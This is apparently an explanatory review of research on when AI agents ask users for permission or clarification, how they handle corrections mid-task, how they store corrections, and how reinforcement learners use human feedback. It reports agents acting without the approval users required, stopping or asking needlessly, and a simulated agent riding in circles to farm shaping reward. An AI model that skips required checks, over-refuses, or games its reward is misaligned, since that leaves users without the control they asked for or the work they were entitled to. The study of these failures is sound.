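An agent that knows something is missing still has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that have exactly one missing piece. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. It must choose from a list the question that would make the problem solvable, which here is how many eggs Janet had at the start.

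The models scored over 80% on school mathematics but only 40% to 50% on harder problems in logic and in planning how to stack blocks. They sometimes chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the same problem, which shows that solving a problem and spotting what is missing from it are separate skills. In the planning problems, they seldom answered "not sure", although that option was available. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

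In ordinary work, there is rarely one correct question. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from longer tasks and let agents question a simulated user. An AI judge then looked for faults in the questions and most often found several questions packed into one. In trials where the agent asked anything, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Across all the models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed.

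### DelegationBench

Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (October 2026) tests whether agents know when to stop and check with the user. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model has to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

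These two versions form one of 48 matched pairs, each designed to change a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models judged each one five times.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. In this version, the models had to decide what to do without being given a proposed action. They could still ask the user at any point.

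| Model | Acted when most students would have stopped | Stopped when most students would have acted | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
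| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The models differed much more in how often they missed a check than in how often they stopped needlessly. All ten asked less often when they had to do the work than when they only had to judge. The two Gemini models looked the most careful when judging but almost never asked when using tools. A company that chose an agent by its judgements alone could get a much less cautious one than it expected. The experiment cannot show why the models asked less when doing the work, because its two versions differed in several ways at once.

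A high score could also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for words suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The rule could detect words associated with risk without detecting what made an action risky.

The students are a weak standard because they agreed only moderately with one another. Only eight scenarios had "ask for a missing fact" as the majority label, so the results are mainly about permission and provide little evidence about clarifying questions. The scenarios were also short and invented.

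Three of the models did far better when Pochampally gave them an explicit policy, choosing correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. A company that wants its agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable should therefore give it that rule in writing rather than rely on its judgement.

The wording of the question also mattered. When a model stopped to ask, Pochampally replied with a plain "yes". The model then acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing, such as "Now or tomorrow?", which "yes" does not answer.

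### Trust and timing

The hotel calculation covers a single booking, but skipping a question can also affect how people treat the agent later. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, showed 30 people records of agents that offered help unprompted. In one, a user tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding language revision sessions to a calendar. The agent does this on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking. The session is correct and causes no conflict.

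Participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting such a preference, and rose by only 1.27 points when the agent started respecting it again. In records where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the final action as appropriate.

The participants only read about these agents, so their trust might change differently over weeks of real work. The result also covers only cases where the user had explicitly demanded approval, so it doesn't show that people want more questions in general. But if an employee has said "ask me before you pay", a correct booking made without asking can still reduce their trust, which the 60-minute estimate leaves out.

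Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of models and agent software with simulated users who had different preferences about approval. Claude Opus 5, which did the tasks best, matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time.

Timing affected whether people wanted help. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with their current work, but accepted help prepared while they were away in 97.8%, even though it needed correcting the next morning. If a question can wait, an agent could therefore continue with other parts of the task and ask when the employee is free. It should ask immediately if every later step depends on the answer.

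Bui and Evangelopoulos restate Horvitz's rule for coding agents and include staying silent as an option. They compared the public documentation of five deployed products and found no description of calculating how much an interruption would disrupt the user or of deliberately choosing silence. The companies may do so without disclosing it.

### Learning from past responses

An agent can estimate how much checking a person wants by learning from their previous answers. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that does this. In the paper's survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened.

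Hedwig records which changes a developer approves or denies. A small statistical model scores each new action using that history and features such as the size of the change and whether it affects security. In the demonstrated version, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer. Rules such as never changing a particular folder apply whatever the score.

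The researchers tested Hedwig with invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. Each version made the same 11 changes to a program, and an AI judge decided which ones that developer would have wanted to review. For the cautious developer, Hedwig stopped six times and caught all four changes that needed review. Claude Code, which had the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped for only two of those four changes. For the permissive developer, no change needed review, but Hedwig still stopped four times, while Claude Code did not stop.

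This was a single run with no real developers. Hedwig is a prototype that hasn't had a formal user study, so nobody yet knows whether it saves people time or catches more of their mistakes. If a tired developer approved changes without reading them, Hedwig would learn to ask less when it shouldn't. A developer who notices this can withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to a program's public interface, and Hedwig will then ask about every change there.

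## What happens to a correction given in the middle of a task?

Suppose the booking agent has chosen a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday morning and a flight home on Thursday evening. It has paid for the flight home but not the flight out, ordered a taxi to the airport, and reserved a room in Cascais for two nights. Then the employee writes, "Arrive the evening before." A human assistant would see at once how that affects each booking. An agent built on a language model has to notice the message, work out what it changes, undo what is now wrong, and replan the rest.

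### From a message to a new plan

An agent usually works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. If a message arrives during an action, the model cannot act on it until the software passes it on, and the old plan may still be running until then. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user asks it, partway through, to leave a program's interface alone and change only the code behind it. The software has to discard any output from the abandoned plan, but the model's reading of the existing code is still useful. Similarly, the booking agent should stop a pending payment for Tuesday's flight but keep the fares it has already found.

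Some agents read the message and carry on as before. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer service agents with simulated customers who changed their goals during a conversation. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged the new goal and kept handling the request itself in 92% of cases, compared with 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (both are now old models). Agents that acknowledged a new goal could still work inefficiently. On new retail tasks, GPT-4o picked up 88% of the changes, but 89% of its tool calls were redundant, mostly because it kept looking up the same information.

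The agent then has to decide whether the message adds to the goal, revises it or cancels part of it. "Arrive the evening before" does all three:

| Finished work | Effect of the correction | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the 6 a.m. flight on Tuesday | Now wrong | Search for flights on Monday evening |
| Ordered a taxi for that flight | No longer needed | Cancel it |
| Reserved a room for Tuesday and Wednesday nights | Incomplete | Add Monday night, or find another room |
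| Paid for the flight home on Thursday | Still right | Keep it |

The employee did not repeat the £900 limit, but it still applies. If the extra night takes the total to £940, the agent should report the conflict and ask which requirement matters more.

### How far back to go

An agent that has already acted on the old instruction could start again, but it would then cancel bookings that were fine. *Revisable by Design* sorts actions by what it takes to undo them and proposes a rule for this situation. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the correction and that it cannot undo exactly. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, then makes a new plan from that point.

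*Revisable by Design* tests the rule on three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each, including arranging travel. Each correction contradicted something the agent had already done and could undo only with some loss. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and an AI judge scored the outcome from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Average quality | Finished steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the agent knew from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
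| Start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add the correction to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict produced about the same quality as starting again and threw away far less work. But it used more computing, about 137,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 117,000 for starting again.

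Whether going back helped also depended on the kind of correction. It helped when the user narrowed the requirements, scoring 2.72 compared with 1.92 for carrying on. It didn't help when the user added a requirement, scoring 3.60 compared with 3.63 for carrying on.

*Revisable by Design* also proves that, under certain assumptions about costs, no other point to return to is better. An earlier point would discard more good work, and a later one would leave the conflict in place. But the proof covers only which point to return to, not which later steps to keep. If the agent had paid for the Tuesday flight and then for the flight home, the rule would cancel both, although only the Tuesday flight was wrong.

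### Undoing without doing more damage

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The agent needs a full record of how things were before, it must be able to restore them without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An agent can therefore delete an entry from the employee's private calendar, but it cannot take back an email to the client.

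Restoring a saved copy can also destroy someone else's work. If the agent edits a shared itinerary, a colleague adds a dinner reservation, and the agent then restores the version it saved before its own edit, the reservation is lost. Waghmare and Sufi produced this kind of loss with text files. A program that merged the changes kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but did not merge them when they overlapped.

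The agent also has to remember why it went back. If it returns to the moment before it chose the Tuesday flight and forgets everything since, it may choose the same flight again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment together but keeps information from the earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a rollback itself, as long as it gives a concrete reason. The agent then returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

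### A benchmark of interrupted web agents

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle interruptions while using websites. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a map.

A language model rewrote each task's instruction so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unwanted restriction. The model also wrote a message correcting the instruction, and the researchers reviewed these messages by hand. An agent then followed the flawed instruction to the end, and the researchers counted its actions. They replayed a set proportion of those actions, usually the first 60%, then inserted the message and let the agent continue.

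The table shows how often each model completed the corrected task:

| Model | Added a detail | Revised a mistake | Retracted a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Agents that never received the message did much worse. They completed 1% to 5% of the tasks that contained a mistake, 8% to 13% of those that lacked a detail, and 13% to 30% of those that had an unwanted restriction. The last group is easier because an agent that obeys an unwanted restriction can still reach the right answer.

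All six models date from 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. Zou and colleagues also did not compare these results with runs in which the agent had the right instruction from the start, so some of the failures may have been due to difficult websites rather than the interruption.

An agent can understand a correction and still fail to apply it, as happened in one map task. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had requested directions on the map, the user added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. A successful agent changed the field and recalculated the routes. A booking agent could make the same mistake by changing the day to Monday in its plan but leaving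 Tuesday in the airline's search form.

Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the message. When the message added a detail, the interrupted runs took about as many actions on average as runs without it, but the models usually wrote more, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing about 1,700 extra tokens per task. The most wasteful cases were rare. In four tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the added detail, the model took an average of 22 more actions after receiving the detail and still failed.

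Late corrections did not always lower the completion rate, even though they contradict more finished work than early ones. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the correction came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Sonnet's rate fell from 47% to 42% between the same two points.

The researchers also tried up to three interruptions of mixed kinds. Opus completed 5% of tasks with none of the messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. DeepSeek improved from 5% to 12% and then 21%, but the third message brought no further gain. Every message supplied something the task needed, so these increases do not mean that interruptions are helpful in themselves. Even with all three, Opus did worse than it had when a single message corrected the instruction, perhaps because it had more separate changes to reconcile.

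### Attaching a correction to one branch

An agent that keeps its plan as one long list has to check every step against a correction. A hierarchical task network gives the plan more structure. It breaks a goal into subtasks, then breaks those into smaller ones until it reaches actions the agent can carry out. The Lisbon trip might look like this:

- Travel out
  - Choose a flight
  - Get to the airport
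- Stay in Cascais
  - Choose a hotel
  - Reserve the nights
- Travel home
  - Choose a flight
  - Get to the airport

The employee can attach "arrive the evening before" to the "Travel out" branch. The agent then replans that branch and leaves "Travel home" unchanged, whatever order it made the bookings in.

The tree does not show every connection, though. The new arrival date also affects the hotel, which is on another branch, and the £900 limit covers the whole trip. The agent therefore also needs explicit conditions, for example that the first hotel night must match the arrival date. Without them, it could replan the flight correctly but leave the employee without a hotel room on Monday.

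*HierarchiCraft* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around such a network. A language model drafts an outline, and the system converts it into methods. A method is one way to break a task into subtasks, with the conditions under which it applies. The screen shows the same tree that the planner uses, so the user can pause at any branch, hide finished branches and inspect one that seems wrong.

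The user can correct the plan by picking another method that the system offers, editing a step on the screen, or describing a new method in ordinary language. The system applies the change to the current task and stores it for later ones. For example, it might store "take an evening flight the day before" as a method that applies when the first meeting starts before noon. If a method works or the user approves it, the system raises the method's score and becomes more likely to suggest it again.

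The design grew out of a study in which ten people used three other agents for everyday tasks. In one task, the agent had to book a hotel for July 4 to 12 but selected July 9 to 12. After the participant corrected it, the agent fixed the start date but got the end date wrong, selecting July 4 to August 12. Even when the agent eventually got the dates right, participants doubted that it had learned anything. One participant wanted the agent to check its understanding after each correction.

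That study supports the case for showing people what a correction has changed, but it did not test HierarchiCraft. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues also report that a comparative evaluation found improvements in understanding, oversight and confidence, but the draft gives no results from that evaluation. It is therefore still unclear whether the tree helps people correct an agent faster or more accurately.

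### Where the correction goes afterwards

The Lisbon trip is over, and the employee has a morning meeting in Madrid next month. They may have to ask for an evening flight again, depending on where the agent stored the correction.

| Where it is kept | What it looks like | How to take it back |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | "Arrive the evening before", with the messages around it | Send another message, or leave the conversation out next time |
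| A memory or rule | "When the first meeting is before noon, fly the evening before" | Edit or delete the entry |
| The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | A stronger tendency to choose evening flights | Train the model again, or return to an earlier version |

Keeping the conversation is the simplest option, and it preserves the context that many corrections need. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which real users corrected or clarified a coding agent's work. In 41% of them, the user pointed out a problem without stating what the result should be. A correction such as "That's far too early" is no use as a stored rule unless the agent knows it refers to a 6 a.m. flight.

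LiveAsset tries to condense the useful part of that context. It compares the agent's work before and after each correction, then stores an explanation of what the user wanted and why, requirements it can check, and any relevant facts. In the paper's example, the agent drafts a video review of a hair styler that includes the line "I save 10 min", and the user objects because they have never timed it. LiveAsset stores that fact, along with a requirement to leave a placeholder when the time is unknown. If the claim reappears when the user later asks for a shorter review, a checker can catch it and send the draft back before the user sees it.

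The researchers compared LiveAsset with other ways of keeping corrections. A simulated user corrected the agent's work, and the agent then did the same tasks again from the beginning. The table shows how many of the requirements from the earlier corrections it met when it ran on GPT-6 Luna:

| What the agent kept | Research and reports | Shopping and travel advice | Orders and bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
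| Nothing | 22% | 13% | 23% |
| The full conversation | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| A set of written instructions | 55% | 70% | 73% |
| Short memories, found by search | 61% | 85% | 69% |
| Rules with automatic checks | 74% | 88% | 73% |
| LiveAsset's explanations, requirements and facts | 93% | 95% | 90% |

Using the full conversation worked at least as well as most of the more elaborate methods, which suggests that summaries often lose something important. LiveAsset seems to preserve part of this in its explanations. When the researchers removed only the explanations, the share of requirements the agent met fell by 3 to 14 percentage points.

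Repeating a task is easier than applying a correction to a new task. On one set of related but different tasks, LiveAsset scored 96% with GPT-6 Luna, while using the full conversation scored 93%. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, using the full conversation was clearly better, at 96% to LiveAsset's 87%. LiveAsset used fewer tokens per task than the full conversation with GPT-6 Luna but more with DeepSeek.

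LiveAsset's checker reviews the work after the agent's tools have acted but before the user sees the reply, so it would catch a ticket for the wrong date only after the agent had paid for it.

### Rules from failed attempts

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a simpler memory in simulated customer service at a bank. The model never changed. After each conversation, the agent wrote down a rule that described a situation and what to do in it, and it could search those rules during later conversations. It could also consult about 700 policy documents.

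The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In one version of the experiment, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. These corrections came after an attempt had ended, so they could help only with the next one.

| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given the correct actions after a failure |
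|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These averages cover all four attempts, including the first, when the agent had seen no correction for the task. Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections completed 48 of the 97 tasks on the fourth attempt, compared with 26 on the first.

The rules also helped models that hadn't written them. Mistral Large completed 28.9% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, more than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. A company that switches to a new model could therefore keep at least some of what its employees taught the old one.

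A stored correction did not guarantee that the agent would always get the task right. When Mistral Large learned from corrections, it repeated a success on its next attempt at the same task only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned only from verdicts, although it then had fewer successes to repeat. The experiment used the same tasks throughout, so it shows that agents can learn to handle recurring situations but does not show whether they can apply a lesson to a new kind of request.

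### Changing the model itself

A correction saved in memory helps only if the agent finds it and follows it. Changing the model's weights removes the need to look up the correction, but one correction is very little to train on. It can show that an attempt was bad without showing what a better one would look like.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets more out of each piece of feedback by having the agent practise. After a task, the agent makes seven more attempts in copies of the original workspace, with no further feedback from the user. The original version of the model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent towards the better ones.

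The researchers tested this with Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that a company could run on its own computers. On a 100-point scale, over a long series of tasks, the agent scored an average of 10.7 points higher than the unchanged model on AI research tasks and 4.5 points higher on office tasks. A method that looked up successful past cases gained 2.5 and 0.9 points, and one that wrote reusable instructions lowered scores on both. Training on feedback can damage a model's other abilities, but the agent's average on seven general tests barely changed.

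These results are compatible with the success of memory in the bank experiment. Tan and colleagues found that small models often did not read the stored instructions, or could not carry them out when they did. Larger models may be better at using a written rule, so changing their weights could have less of an advantage.

Practice also requires a safe copy of the task. An agent can copy a folder of spreadsheets and analyse it seven more times. For the Lisbon trip, it would need a realistic simulation of the airline's website, because it can't book seven more real flights to find out which works best.

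### What simulated users leave out

Software or a language model played the user in all the LiveAsset, bank and single-feedback experiments. This lets researchers run thousands of tasks, but it also makes the corrections unusually reliable. LiveAsset's simulated user had access to the criteria that the researchers later used for scoring, and tracked which requirements the agent had not yet met. In the bank experiment, the verdicts and the actions given as correct were never wrong.

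A real employee will miss some problems and give some wrong corrections. Tan and colleagues simulated some of this by withholding half of the feedback or making as much as 80% of it misleading. Their agent improved less but still did better than the untrained model, partly because the marking scheme was also based on the task itself. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only 20 training steps, and artificially misleading feedback may not resemble the mistakes people make, since someone who believes in an outdated rule will repeat it every time.

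### One trip or every trip?

The employee may have asked to arrive the evening before because Tuesday's first meeting is at nine. If the agent stores "always arrive the evening before", it will pay for an unnecessary hotel night whenever the first meeting starts in the afternoon.

LiveAsset's explanations are useful because the reason behind a correction is the best guide to how widely it applies. If the agent knows about the nine o'clock meeting, it can limit the rule to morning meetings. Otherwise, it could apply the correction only to this trip, or ask "Should I do this whenever you have a morning meeting?" The question takes a few seconds and could prevent an unwanted hotel night on every later trip.

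Even a carefully worded rule can be applied where it doesn't fit. Tablan and colleagues point out that a rule general enough to help in new situations can also apply to one that only looks similar. For example, a video call at nine on Tuesday looks like a morning meeting, but the employee can take it from Manchester. In the bank experiment, Mistral Large solved 13 tasks at least once without memory and 10 of those 13 when it learned from corrections. A loss that small could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show how often rules are misapplied.

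Deleting a wrong rule fixes only future decisions. The extra hotel nights stay booked until someone finds and cancels them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that very few systems could trace and reverse the decisions that a bad memory had caused. An agent that records which rule led to each booking would at least give the employee a list to check.

### When corrections conflict

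A later correction may replace an earlier one or add to it. If the employee first asks for an evening arrival and then writes "nothing that lands after ten at night", the agent should follow both. Liu and colleagues designed LiveAsset to keep every earlier requirement that the new feedback does not contradict. In one test, a team had replaced the label for its notes. LiveAsset recorded that the old label was out of date, and the agent used the new one while following the earlier instructions about what the notes should contain.

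The bank agent protected its rules more strictly. If a rule came from a verified correction, the agent could not weaken it based on its own conclusions and had to record any disagreement in a separate note. This stops one confusing conversation from spoiling a good rule, but it could also keep a rule in place after the bank's policy has changed, so such a system needs a way to retire old rules.

Conflicting instructions from different people are harder to handle because the newest one may not be the one to follow. If the employee wants to arrive the evening before and the finance department has told the agent not to book extra hotel nights, the agent needs to know who has the final say over travel spending. If nobody has told it, it should show the employee both instructions and hold off on paying for Monday night.

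## How can a system use human knowledge while it is still learning?

A booking agent that can already book trips can store an employee's correction and look it up next time, but a system learning a task from scratch doesn't yet have a plan worth correcting. It tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its policy, and at first most of its attempts fail. A person watching can often tell immediately which attempts are hopeless, and using that knowledge could let the system skip thousands of them.

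Suppose a robot is learning to carry coffee from a kitchen to a desk. It turns left out of the kitchen, and the person watching presses a button marked "good". The robot needs a rule for turning that press into a change in its policy. Researchers have built such rules around at least four meanings of "good":

| Meaning of "good" | Method | What the robot does with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is some extra reward" | Reward shaping | Adds it to the reward from the task |
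| "I approve of that" | TAMER | Learns to predict approval and picks the action with the highest prediction |
| "That was better than what you usually do" | COACH | Makes the action more likely |
| "That was probably the right action" | Policy shaping | Raises its estimate that the action is the best one |

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) suggests that human knowledge helps almost any learner find a good policy faster. This is often true, but each rule for using that knowledge relies on assumptions about how people teach, and a learner can fail badly when those assumptions are false.

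### Feedback as a reward

If a robot fetching coffee earns a reward only when the coffee reaches a desk, it may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, such as a point for every step towards the desk. But if the robot loses no points for stepping away, it can earn points forever by stepping back and forth. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in circles to keep collecting the reward for progress.

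Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The developer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising that state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of:

> F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the number of steps left to the desk, moving from four steps away to three earns −3 − (−4) = 1 point. Moving back earns −4 − (−3) = −1 point, so going back and forth earns nothing.

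The same cancellation happens on any route, because the robot gains the potential of each state when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Only the first and last states affect the total extra reward, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some tasks.

Many learners store Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding the shaping reward has the same effect as adding the potential Φ(s) to the learner's starting Q-values. Given the same experiences, a learner with the shaping reward and one with the adjusted starting values make the same updates and, under the usual rules for choosing actions, behave identically.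 The developer's knowledge therefore serves as an initial estimate that the learner can revise with experience.

Poor starting Q-values don't change which policy is best, but they can make it harder to find. If they are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the starting Q-values and the rewards in the task. They also derived how adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing which states it favours.

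This guarantee applies to a potential that a developer writes in advance. Someone who presses "good" whenever the robot approaches the desk will rarely remember to subtract a point each time it retreats, so their feedback could teach the robot to go in circles.

### Feedback as something to predict

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids this problem by not adding up the trainer's approval over time. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assumed that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads. The robot therefore only has to predict how much the trainer would approve of each available action and choose the highest-rated one. It ignores any reward from the task itself.

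The prediction comes from a model, Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the trainer's approval of action a in state s. When the trainer gives feedback h, a simple version of the model changes as follows:

> error = h − Ĥ(s, a)
>
> new weights = old weights + step size × error × features of s and a

The features are numbers that describe the situation and the action, such as the distance to the nearest wall. If the model predicted 0.2 for the left turn and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, so the prediction rises for this turn and for similar turns elsewhere. If the trainer gives no feedback, the model stays the same, because the trainer may have looked away.

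People also take time to react. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer had pressed a key, the learner had started another action. It therefore treated each press as feedback on the period between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the actions in that window in proportion to how much of it each one filled. If an action had just ended when the key press arrived, that action would get no credit, the one before it 25%, and the two before that 37.5% each.

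Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and Knox and Stone compared the results with published results for other learners:

| Method | Average lines cleared in game 3 | Average at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
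| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was useful almost immediately, but the best learners without a trainer eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the player any better. Knox and Stone suggested relying on a person's feedback at first and the task's own reward later.

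In the other experiment, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. On average, TAMER beat a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

The trainer may praise the coffee robot warmly the first time it turns towards the desk, but by the fiftieth time the trainer expects the turn and says nothing, or gives a lukewarm "good". TAMER would treat the weaker praise as a sign that the turn has become less desirable. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards in this way, but they did not test it.

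In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) collected feedback from people who had watched learners behave well, moderately or badly. People gave different feedback on the same kind of behaviour depending on what the learner had been doing. The researchers' method, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

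For example, suppose the robot delivers the coffee in 8 minutes by a quick route half the time and in 12 minutes by a slow route the other half. Its average is 10 minutes, so the quick route has an advantage of 2 minutes and the slow one −2. Once the robot always takes the quick route, its average is 8 minutes and that route's advantage is zero, so a trainer who stops praising the robot for taking it is giving accurate feedback.

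COACH changes the numbers that define the policy, called its parameters, in proportion to the feedback:

> new parameters = old parameters + step size × feedback × ∇ log π(a | s)

The policy π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. Under the assumptions MacGlashan and colleagues make, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in the video game Minecraft, where the agent had to learn from screen pixels.

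COACH fixes the problem of rising standards only if trainers compare each action with the learner's usual behaviour. Some may instead judge whether an action was correct, or how good its immediate result was. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed all three kinds of feedback and found that COACH could behave suboptimally with any of them, even the one it was designed for. They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges with all three. This is useful because new trainers seldom explain what they mean by "good".

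### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Trainers also contradict themselves and make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) handles this by treating each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer as uncertain evidence about which action is best.

Their method, called Advise, needs an estimate of C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct. It also counts Δ, the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If there are two possible actions, only one of them is best, and all the labels are about the first, the probability that the first is best is:

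> C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose the trainer is correct 80% of the time and has given the left turn two more approvals than disapprovals. The probability that turning left is best is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. After one approval it would be 80%, and after one approval and one disapproval it would be 50%.

The robot then combines this with what it has learned from the task's rewards by multiplying the two sets of probabilities. If it estimates from rewards alone that the left turn has a 30% chance of being best, the combined probability is (0.3 × 0.64) ÷ (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04), or about 87%. As the robot gains experience and becomes more certain, the trainer's old comments have less influence.

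Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, so that they could control how often it commented and how often it was right. The table shows how much each method gained over learning without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward:

| Simulated teacher | Advise, Pac-Man | Reward shaping, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Reward shaping, Frogger |
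|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comments, always right | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Always comments, right 55% of the time | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Comments 10% of the time, always right | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
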